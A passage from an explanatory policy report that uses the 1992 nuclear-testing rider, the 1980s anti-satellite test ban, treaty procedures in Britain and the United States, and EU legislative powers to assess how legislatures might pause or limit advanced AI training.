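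Negotiators can also remove a rider after one chamber has passed it. The House and Senate write different versions of the defence bill, and a small group of senior members settles the final text in private. Each chamber then votes on the whole package, usually with no chance to amend it, so nobody has to vote against the rider or admit to removing it. Lobbyists use this stage to try to remove limits they oppose. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reports that more than three dozen industry associations asked negotiators on the 2027 defence bill to drop a limit, found only in the Senate's version, on defence firms' share buybacks.

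A rider on a spending bill normally expires with the bill's funding at the end of the fiscal year, on 30 September. Unless its supporters word it to last longer, they have to get it passed again every year.

### The 1992 halt to nuclear tests

In the best-known American case, Congress used a spending bill to stop nuclear tests against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991, and his Russian successor, Boris Yeltsin, kept to it and asked the United States to do the same (von Hippel 2019, *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*). Bush's officials said they needed at least six tests a year.

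On 4 June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 to add a one-year halt on nuclear tests to the defence authorization bill, according to *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, a record of the vote by the environmental group LCV. A House committee also put a one-year halt into the energy and water spending bill, which paid for the tests. The White House objected to that halt and to the bill's $166 million cut to the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The full House then voted 232 to 181 to end the collider altogether, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992). The bill that reached the Senate therefore included the testing halt, which Bush opposed, and left out the collider, which he badly wanted.

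On 3 August, Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, offered a longer-lasting version of the halt. The Congressional Record lists four co-sponsors, all Democrats: George Mitchell, James Exon, Carl Levin and Paul Wellstone. Three of the five sponsors held posts from which they might have blocked the proposal. Mitchell was majority leader, Exon chaired the subcommittee on nuclear forces, and Hatfield was one of the two senators managing the spending bill on the floor.

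The other manager, Bennett Johnston, opposed the amendment. He argued that most American warheads lacked modern safety features and that engineers could not add them without testing. He also put descriptions of 32 nuclear weapons accidents into the record. His committee had proposed a halt with an exception for safety tests. The Senate nevertheless adopted Hatfield's amendment 68 to 26, with 17 Republicans in favour. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* describes this as the first Senate majority for limits that the House had regularly approved. The vote came after Sam Nunn, the respected chairman of the armed services committee, said he would vote yes. On the same day, senators voted 62 to 32 to set aside a proposal to limit the collider's funds, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446*.

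The House accepted the Senate's test limits on 24 September by 224 to 151. A veto would probably have held, because the majority was 26 votes short of the two-thirds of those voting needed to override it. Congress overrode only one of Bush's 36 vetoes, according to the American Institute of Physics. The institute's magazine called the $517 million for the collider an "improbable tradeoff" for the moratorium. A senior Republican, speaking anonymously, said the collider had made a veto politically untenable because Bush needed Texas in that autumn's election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*.

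One anonymous source is weak evidence, but Bush's own words support the account. In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), issued when he signed the bill on 2 October, he first welcomed the collider money and the jobs it would support, then called the test limits "highly objectionable". He promised to seek a new law allowing more tests. A month later he won Texas but lost the election, and Congress cancelled the collider in 1993.

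### The terms of the halt

The enacted text, section 507 of U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5373*, set out three periods:

- From 1 October 1992 to 30 June 1993, the United States could conduct no tests.
- It could then conduct up to 15 over four fiscal years and no more than five in any one reporting period, mainly to check new safety features in warheads.
- After 30 September 1996 it could conduct none, unless a foreign state tested after that date.

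Before any test in the middle period, the president had to send Congress a report that included a plan for a worldwide test ban by the 1996 deadline, and then wait 90 days. Congress could block the tests in that time, but only by a joint resolution, which he could veto.

Supporters did not have to renew Section 507 each year because it begins with "Hereafter" and covers money from any Act "for any other fiscal year". Hatfield's first text had no exception for foreign tests, but the version the Senate passed the same day did. Bush complained that the clause made American testing depend on another country's actions instead of America's own security needs.

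### What happened after 1992

The law's deadline forced Bill Clinton's new administration to decide about nuclear testing in spring 1993. According to one official's account, *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021), White House staff first suggested a treaty that would still permit explosions of up to one kiloton, and no agency wanted to extend the moratorium. The weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests.

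Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, refused to approve them until she had heard from outside experts, including von Hippel, a physicist who opposed testing. By his account, the terms of the rider undermined the laboratories' request, because they allowed safety tests only for adding specific features to existing warheads, and the navy had rejected the only new feature on offer. Clinton sided with O'Leary against his secretaries of defence and state. In July he extended the halt until at least September 1994, as long as no other nation tested, according to the White House's *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993).

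The laboratories also got something in return. Von Hippel recalls one director offering, in effect, to accept the halt if the laboratories received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The administration later guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, part of it for the computer simulations and experiments that replaced test explosions.

China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1993. Clinton ordered preparations so that the United States could test the following year, according to Public Papers of the Presidents (1993), but he never held a test. A worldwide test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the American ban was due to begin, but the Senate later rejected the treaty.

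The part of the rider that looked permanent, a prohibition on nuclear testing, lasted about 19 months, until India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and met the condition for lifting it. Its text is still in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, but the United States has since refrained from testing as a matter of presidential policy. In late 2025 Donald Trump suggested that testing might resume, and by that December it was unclear what, if anything, would change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

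Congress probably brought the end of American testing forward by several years, even though its own ban didn't last. Testing might have ended without Congress, because Clinton supported a test ban before he took office. But he had campaigned to restrict tests first and end them later, and his officials were ready to use the tests that the law allowed. When they arrived, the rider had already stopped testing, and anyone who wanted to resume had to justify each test.

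### The ban on anti-satellite tests

Congress had used the same method in the 1980s against an anti-satellite missile launched from an F-15 fighter. The Soviet Union last tested its own anti-satellite weapon in 1982, and in 1983 announced a moratorium that would last as long as other states showed the same restraint. Opponents of the American missile, led by the California Democrat George Brown, at first won only conditions on testing, such as a requirement that President Ronald Reagan certify that he was trying to negotiate limits. In September 1985 the air force used the missile to destroy an ageing American research satellite.

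That December Congress banned the use of defence funds for another test against an object in space, unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted one. Reagan signed the ban as part of a much larger spending package. Congress renewed it for two more years. The air force could still fire the missile at empty space, and did so twice in 1986, aiming at the heat from stars. But it could not show that the weapon hit satellites reliably. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1988, partly because of the ban and partly because of rising costs.

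This ban had no equivalent of "Hereafter", and it lapsed after the programme ended. In 2008 the US Navy used a different missile to shoot down a failing satellite.

### Would the same method stop AI training?

Both bans stopped programmes that only the government ran. When Congress cut off the money for nuclear tests, nobody else could pay for them. Companies train advanced AI mainly with their own revenue and their investors' money, so withholding federal funds would not halt a training run, though it could stop the Pentagon's own AI projects. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks for limits of that kind in the 2027 defence bill. Congress could also forbid agencies to buy from developers that exceed a compute cap, but a developer with few government customers could give up the contracts.

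A funding rider can stop privately funded work if the work needs federal permission. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from using its money to consider clinical trials in which researchers alter the genes of human embryos in ways that children would inherit. These trials cannot legally begin unless the agency accepts an application, so the rider stops them regardless of who funds them. Training an AI model does not currently require a federal licence. Congress would have to create one, as Sanders and Casar propose, before a rider could prevent the new department from granting it.

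Must-pass bills can also carry prohibitions that do not depend on funding. The defence bill for 2021 required millions of private companies to disclose their owners, and Congress enacted it over Trump's veto. An AI ban could become law the same way, but it would need inspectors and penalties. It would lack the main practical advantage of the two earlier riders, which was that an agency without money had to stop.

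Tests were also easy to detect. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and a destroyed satellite leaves debris that radar can track. Detection had limits, though, and critics of the test-ban treaty doubted that anyone could catch very small explosions. The agency in charge of American nuclear warheads was still working on this problem in September 2026, when it set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). AI training is harder to observe from outside. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers. An American law could require companies to keep records, but a clause that lifts the limit if China breaks it would need evidence from inside Chinese data centres.

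In both cases the rival had already stopped. Mitchell could present the 1992 amendment as an answer to Yeltsin's moratorium and a way to strengthen him against his generals. Mike Kopetski, the Oregon Democrat behind the House's one-year halt, credited the Soviet collapse with "the deciding votes" after years of failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*. China has announced no halt to advanced AI training that Congress could match. Supporters of an AI pause would have to ask their colleagues to make the United States stop first, which neither earlier rider required. An escape clause like the one in section 507 would probably win votes, but a single foreign training run might then end the pause.

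### AI riders in 2025

Recent AI riders have mostly concerned chip exports and state laws. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. It would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The House version of the bill did not include it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against the proposal, and so did White House officials. Negotiators left it out of the final text in early December. The same month, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

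The GAIN AI Act had bipartisan sponsors, and a Senate majority supported the bill that contained it, but negotiators dropped it without a separate vote. The act would not have limited how powerful a model anyone could train. More companies would oppose a compute cap, and it would go to the same negotiators.

Opponents of AI regulation have had trouble with riders too. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the clause. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal money so that it would fit the special rules for budget bills.

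Those rules also let senators force votes on amendments. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and once the clause was certain to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. Many of the 99 wanted a different national standard that would override state laws. House leaders tried to put a similar clause in the defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

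### The 2026 defence and funding bills

By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its defence authorization bill for 2027, but the Senate's version had only been approved in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The separate Senate bill to fund the Pentagon was still a committee draft on 15 November. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described both the authorization and the funding as unsettled, mainly because of disputes over total spending and military action against Iran.

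The most prominent AI proposal for the authorization bill again concerns chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a scandal that drew attention to the company's sales to China, and the board reinstated him after Trump lobbied its members. Legislators from both parties responded by pushing to add export limits from four existing bills to the authorization bill, Lau and colleagues report. One of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from accessing such chips remotely. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding chip restrictions to the final text.

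The proposal to attach chip export limits to the annual defence bill is the nearest recent parallel to 1992. Trump might veto a separate bill on chip exports, but vetoing the defence bill would also reject defence policy that his own party wants. House leaders support the proposal this time, which gives it a better chance than the GAIN AI Act had. The limits would also bind companies, because exporters of advanced chips already need the government's permission to sell them to China. But they would not restrict what American developers can train, and might even leave those developers with more chips.

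Attempts to override state AI laws have moved away from Congress's must-pass bills. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal efforts in the year to late November were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

As of 1 December, negotiators had not settled the defence bill. Any chip limits in it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January. According to Legal 500, there is also a growing risk that the Pentagon will run on stopgap funding all year. A stopgap usually continues the previous year's spending along with its conditions, so new conditions have to wait.

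## Who negotiates, approves and leaves a treaty

A worldwide limit on AI would need an agreement between governments, which legislators do not negotiate. Ministers in Britain and the president in the United States decide whether to open talks, what to offer and whether to sign. Parliament and the Senate can reject a treaty, but neither can make one that the executive does not want.

| Stage | UK | US |
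|---|---|---|
| Decision to negotiate | Prime minister and Cabinet | President |
| Mandate (what negotiators may offer) | Ministers, who need not show it to Parliament | President, through the State Department |
| Signature | Minister or an authorised official | President or an authorised official |
| Legislative approval | No vote required, but the Commons can object | Two-thirds of senators present; for other agreements, an ordinary statute or no vote |
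| Ratification | Government | President, who may still decline |
| Domestic law | Act of Parliament if people's rights or duties change | Usually a statute for crimes, spending or duties on companies |
| Withdrawal | Government, with one large exception | President, in practice |

A state usually signs a major treaty to show that it intends to join, and becomes bound by the treaty only when it ratifies. Between signing and ratifying, it should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join.

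### Britain's 21 sitting days

British ministers make treaties under the **royal prerogative**, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch personally and that ministers now use without Parliament's permission. Parliament can restrict any of these powers by statute, and it restricted the treaty power in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which turned a custom dating from 1924 into law.

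Before ratifying a treaty, a minister must publish it, lay it before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days (days when both Houses sit). If neither House votes against ratification in that time, the government can ratify. If the Commons votes against, the minister can lay a statement explaining why Britain should ratify anyway, which starts another 21 sitting days. MPs can then object again, so in theory they can delay a treaty indefinitely. If only the Lords objects, the minister must give reasons for ratifying but can then go ahead. Ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases, as long as neither House has already voted against the treaty.

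The Commons has never passed an objection to a treaty. The Act gives MPs no right to a debate, so critics must first secure debating time, which ministers mostly control, and then defeat the government in a vote. In January 2024 the Lords voted 214 to 171 that the government should not ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda until the promised safeguards were working, but the treaty took effect three months later.

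Parliament has more control over a treaty's effect in British law. British courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has put its terms into an Act, because otherwise ministers could change the law by making a deal with a foreign government. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore place no duty on a company in London until both Houses had passed a bill. Governments normally get the bill passed before Britain joins the treaty, so that it does not immediately break the terms.

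Britain was quick to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. It signed the treaty in September 1996. In March 1998 Parliament passed an Act that made causing a nuclear explosion punishable by life imprisonment, and the government, which wanted the treaty and had a large majority, ratified it in April.

### Two-thirds of the Senate, and ways round it

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present consent. When all 100 attend, 34 can block a treaty. The House has no vote. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president then decides whether to ratify on those terms.

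Presidents usually avoid this vote by making **executive agreements**, which do not need two-thirds of the Senate. These account for more than nine in ten of the international agreements that the United States has made since 1939. A president can make some of them under his own constitutional powers, such as those over diplomacy or the armed forces. For others he relies on an ordinary statute, which Congress may pass before or after the talks. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with 61 senators in favor and 38 against, too few in favor for a treaty.

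An AI agreement could take the same form, but the House would also have to approve it. Opponents in the Senate could filibuster the statute, so supporters would need 60 votes there, compared with 67 for a treaty. Congress can agree beforehand to rule out a filibuster, as it had for the trade agreement.

A 1961 law bars the president from committing the United States to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes a law. It is unclear whether this covers limits on general-purpose AI models. Lawyers for the armed forces could argue that a compute cap limits weapons development, while a president who wanted a deal could reply that companies train these models for civilian customers.

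### The test-ban treaty in the Senate

Bill Clinton signed the test-ban treaty on the day it opened and sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up. He told Clinton in January 1998 that the committee would first consider the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and changes to a missile-defence treaty. Helms expected to defeat both, and Clinton was in no hurry to send him either. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings.

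That autumn Democrats threatened to hold up other Senate business. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, surprised them by offering a vote within two weeks, and they accepted. Terry Deibel's *The Death of a Treaty* (2002) describes how two Republicans, Jon Kyl and Paul Coverdell, had spent months quietly collecting commitments to vote no without the Democrats noticing. When Lott made his offer, the two senators already had more than the 34 they needed.

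Clinton soon saw that he would lose and asked the Senate to postpone the vote, as did 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans. But the Senate had set the timetable by unanimous consent, and a few conservatives refused to change it. Lott did not overrule them. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it. Opponents argued that nobody could reliably detect very small tests and that American warheads might deteriorate without testing. Senators on both sides had endorsements from retired commanders and former officials.

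The treaty would have lost even under simple majority rule, since 51 senators voted against it. The two-thirds rule affected what happened before the vote. Kyl and Coverdell could be certain of winning with a third of the Senate, so their leader could safely allow a vote, while Clinton needed at least 22 Republicans even if every Democrat supported him. Some of the 24 Republicans who wanted to postpone the vote might have voted yes after long hearings and some negotiated conditions. But because Helms had delayed for two years, the hearings took place in a single week, after Lott had set the date.

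The defeat did not cancel the American signature. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, told other governments that the United States would still meet its obligations as a signatory, which angered senators who thought they had settled the question. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but neither withdrew the signature nor resumed testing. The United States kept paying for the monitoring network that detects explosions.

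The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and the United States is one of several that have not. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, saying it was matching the American position. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so this one went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, and a later Senate could take it up without a new submission.

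The United States' restraint since 1999 is only partly encouraging for AI. A government can follow an unratified treaty in its own programme, as the United States has, but its signature alone gives courts no grounds to order private companies to stop training AI models.

### Leaving

The Constitution does not say who can end a treaty. When President Carter decided to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought it was a political question that judges should not decide. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it too early to rule because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president.

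Presidents have treated the outcome as permission to leave treaties on their own. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019. Congress then required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from Open Skies, a treaty that allowed observation flights over military sites. Trump gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department said the requirement was unconstitutional. In December 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new Act of Congress. If a president tried to leave anyway, the ban would create the open conflict that Powell found missing, but its legal force is still disputed.

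British ministers can also leave a treaty under the prerogative, and the 2010 Act gives Parliament no say in the decision. The Supreme Court set out an exception in the *Miller* case of 2017. It held by 8 to 3 that ministers could not begin leaving the European Union without an Act of Parliament, because Parliament had made EU law part of British law and withdrawal would remove rights that people held under it.

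An AI treaty would probably have a withdrawal clause, as arms treaties usually do, so a new president could end American participation in a few months. The domestic statute implementing the treaty would last longer, since only another statute can repeal it. Legislators who want a lasting limit therefore have a reason to leave out any clause that would end the domestic law when the treaty ends. Companies would object that they might then face a ban that their foreign competitors did not.

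### Ordering a government to negotiate

The British and American superintelligence bills would both direct their governments to seek an international ban, but the two legislatures have very different powers to give such an order.

Parliament can require ministers to seek an international agreement. Section 17 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 said that a minister "must seek to negotiate" an agreement letting unaccompanied child refugees in Europe join relatives in Britain. ControlAI's draft uses similar wording, saying that the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition. In January 2020 a government with a new majority replaced the 2018 duty with a duty to publish a policy statement, and no agreement followed.

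A more precise order worked better. In September 2019, when the government had lost its majority, MPs passed a backbench Act requiring Boris Johnson to ask the EU to postpone Brexit. The Act set a deadline and included the text of the letter he had to send. Johnson sent it unsigned, with another letter arguing against the delay, and the EU still agreed to postpone. Parliament could dictate a single request to a body likely to accept it, but talks with China about inspecting data centres would require hundreds of decisions that no Act could write out beforehand.

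ControlAI's draft says what the agreement should contain, including inspections and ways of inducing other states to join, but it provides no penalty for a minister who fails to secure an agreement. Instead, the Home Secretary would report to Parliament every year, and the first report would have to set out Britain's negotiating objectives and assess where to pursue them. A judge might rule that a minister who did nothing had broken the law, but judges would be very reluctant to decide whether a minister had tried hard enough. The reporting duty may be the more useful part, because MPs could compare each year's results with the published aims.

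Congress is in a weaker position. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), a company accused of selling machine guns to Bolivia challenged an arms embargo that Congress had authorised the president to impose. The Supreme Court upheld the embargo. Justice George Sutherland called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations and Congress "powerless to invade" the field of negotiation. The case did not require these remarks, since Congress and the president were on the same side, but presidents' lawyers have relied on them ever since.

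*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) did involve a conflict between Congress and the president. Congress had ordered the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any American born in Jerusalem who asked, although presidents had refused to recognise any state's sovereignty over the city. The Court struck down the order by 6 to 3, holding that only the president can recognise foreign states. The majority declined to give him unlimited control of foreign affairs and listed powers that Congress keeps, such as regulating foreign trade. But it also said that only the president can negotiate treaties.

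Congress faces the same difficulty when it tries to stop talks. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The office's director joined talks with Chinese officials anyway, at a cost of about $3,500. Congress's auditors found that this broke the law, but the Justice Department said that Congress could not use its control of money to dictate who conducts diplomacy.

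A law ordering Trump to negotiate a ban would therefore probably be unenforceable. The bill from Sanders and Casar is more cautious. According to its summary, it would make international agreements "the international policy of the United States". Roll Call reports that the new AI department would have to pursue those agreements with the State Department. Presidents often sign bills containing such clauses but announce that they will treat the clauses as advice. The bill also calls for export controls, which would not depend on the president's willingness to negotiate, because Congress can regulate trade itself.

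### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham's proposed compact on AI is an executive initiative that no legislature ordered. 10 Downing Street calls for "international agreement" on its four principles but does not specify a legal form. Burnham seems to have a declaration in mind. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that at the United Nations in September he praised the small working groups that the G20 set up in the 2008 financial crisis to agree on principles for each country to carry out.

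The G20 has no founding treaty and normally issues non-binding statements. A recent example is G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, from a meeting in North Carolina. It deals largely with jobs and training, and governments support its objectives "voluntarily".

If the Manchester Compact is not binding in international law, Trump could join it without the Senate's approval. British ministers would not have to lay it before Parliament, and MPs could not object to it under the 2010 Act, which covers only binding agreements. A binding compact would have to wait 21 sitting days in Parliament. If leaders signed it at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, that wait would probably end in late January 2028, after the Christmas recess. Britain would still need an Act to impose rules on companies, unless Parliament had already given ministers the power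 to make them.

Legislatures can also delay a G20 promise, even though it is not a treaty. In 2010 G20 leaders backed a plan to give large developing countries more votes in the International Monetary Fund, which lends to states in financial trouble. The plan could not take effect without American consent, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

The compact will be harder to get approved abroad than at home. The G20 works by consensus, and the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) lists its members as 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Trump told the UN in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. Russia is a member, but British sanctions will keep Vladimir Putin out of Manchester. When The Economist asked whether Britain could bring the United States and China together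 on supervising AI, the prime minister said it "feels challenging" (Hornung, *Burnham*, 2026).

A text that all the negotiating countries can accept may be too general to limit anything. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, the head of ControlAI, proposes starting with bilateral agreements. Meanwhile, Burnham has offered other governments the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which he can do without consent from anyone abroad.

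### The US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They were to hold another exchange by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement calls the talks simply an AI dialogue.

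Talks between governments on an AI incident channel need no vote in Congress. American presidents set up the hotline to Moscow in 1963 and agreed rules with the Soviet Union for avoiding naval collisions in 1972 without sending either agreement to the Senate. An incident channel is similar because it asks each government to share information and places no requirements on companies. Congress may learn what the two sides agree, because a law in effect since 2023 requires the State Department to send it important non-binding agreements as well as binding ones.

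Some members of Congress want the talks to go further. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that include a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reports. Trump could promise China such inspections in an executive agreement, but he would need legal authority to send inspectors into an American company's data centre. Existing emergency or export laws might provide some of that authority. A lasting inspection system would almost certainly need a statute, and China would want to know before signing whether Congress would pass it.

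### The Council of Europe convention

One binding AI treaty exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed that day. The convention enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had done so a year after it opened.

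The convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. It exempts national security. Ratifying it would not limit how powerful an AI system could become. The closest it comes to a pause is requiring states to assess whether some uses are so incompatible with human rights that they need "a moratorium or ban", and a government could do that without banning anything. Joe Biden's administration signed the convention for the United States, but only the sitting president can ask the Senate to approve it.

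### The case for leaving diplomacy to the executive

Foreign governments need to know whom they are dealing with. A negotiator must be able to offer to accept inspectors in exchange for a lower compute cap, withdraw the offer, and keep it secret until the other side replies. An assembly of 650 can't do this, and if it published a mandate, China would learn the least that Britain would accept. Speed also matters when an AI system is attacking networks in several countries. Ministers also have the intelligence reports, many of which they cannot share with Parliament.

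These arguments apply to the bargaining itself, and are weaker as reasons to keep legislators from setting aims before the talks begin. A strict legislature can even help its own negotiator, who can truthfully say that a softer deal would never pass. The political scientist Robert Putnam made this point in a 1988 article, but also warned that no deal is possible if the legislature is too strict.

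Congress and the president can share the work of making an agreement, as they have on trade. Under a 2015 statute, Congress listed its objectives for trade agreements and required the president to consult members during the talks. In return, it promised a prompt vote on the finished agreement, with no amendments and no filibuster. Trump used this procedure for his trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which the Senate passed by 89 to 10 in January 2020. The statute expired the next year.

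Congress could make the same offer for AI, promising a quick vote on any agreement with China that included inspections and a limit on training. British ministers could do something similar without a statute by publishing their objectives for the Manchester summit, as the Commons business committee has asked, and letting MPs debate them beforehand. But a promised vote helps only a president who wants an agreement. Trump wanted his trade deal, whereas he describes AI as a race that the United States must win.

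## Legislatures that lack the power to set the limit

Some legislators who support limits on AI sit in bodies that could not impose them even if every member voted in favour. Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce most EU laws. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures cannot legislate on national security, and an American state can regulate AI only as far as Congress and the federal courts allow. A campaign that counts these legislators among its supporters gains publicity and sometimes influence, but may gain no votes on the law it wants.

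Before counting a legislature's members, it is worth checking who can introduce bills there, whether its powers cover the subject, and who can override its decisions.

| Legislature | Who can start a bill | Power to halt AI training | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | The European Commission, with few exceptions | Shared with national ministers, once the Commission proposes a law | The Commission, by proposing nothing; ministers, by refusing to agree |
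| Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | Their own members | Almost certainly none | UK Parliament; Supreme Court |
| US state legislature | Its own members | Some, at least within the state | Governor; Congress; federal courts |

### Asking the European Commission for a law

Most EU laws need the agreement of the elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. But both normally have to wait for the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. MEPs can start a law only on a few subjects, such as European elections and their own duties, according to the European Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*.

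Members of the European Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law. Article 225 of the treaty, in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), requires a majority of all members for such a request, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. According to *The European Parliament as legislator*, the Commission must reply within three months. It can then propose a law within a year, include one in the next year's programme, or refuse if it gives detailed reasons.

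The European Parliament has complained that most of its requests for legislation from 2011 to 2019 produced no suitable proposal. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to answer future requests with legislation, subject to some legal conditions. In 2022 MEPs voted 420 to 117 for a right to propose laws themselves, but this would require a treaty change that every member state would have to ratify.

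The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws so that a single drafter can work out how each would fit 27 legal systems. Small states may also trust the Commission more than a Parliament in which Germany has 96 members and Malta six. MEPs object that they are the only EU politicians voters elect directly, yet they cannot propose the laws they promised.

### The 2017 request on robots

On 16 February 2017 MEPs used Article 225 to ask the Commission to propose a law on robots and AI. They adopted the request by 451 votes to 138, well above the 376 they then needed. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* called for a register of advanced robots, an EU agency for robotics and AI, and rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons"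 liable for the damage they cause.

The National Law Review reports that the Commission responded three months later, on 16 May, with a paper announcing a series of initiatives. *Civil law rules on robotics*, in The Parliament Magazine, contains an early answer to the request on liability, which was that EU laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. The one-year deadline passed without the law that MEPs had asked for.

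In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, after von der Leyen had promised legislation and MEPs had made further requests. It proposed a directive on liability for AI in September 2022, five years and seven months after the original request, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. It never proposed electronic personhood, which many experts had opposed. One part of the request did become law, in revised rules on defective products that cover software. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, almost ten years after the vote.

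In October 2026 MEPs argued again about the abandoned liability directive, according to *В Европарламенте поссорились из-за правил ответственности для создателей ИИ* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian summary of a Politico report. Centre-left and Green members wanted developers to pay for damage from AI-assisted hacking, while centre-right members opposed new burdens on business. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had dropped the directive because member states and MEPs could not agree on it. Politico also mentions the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. The Commission caused most of the delay, but Parliament's divisions made the directive easier to abandon.

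MEPs have much more power once a suitable bill is in front of them. In January 2026, 57 of them called for a ban on apps that generate fake nude images, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act two months earlier, so Parliament added the ban to that proposal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) records the vote of 26 March as 569 to 45. The Council agreed, and the ban took effect on 2 December. MEPs could try to add a compute cap to another revision of the AI Act, but far more of their colleagues would oppose it.

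### Calls for limits in the European Parliament

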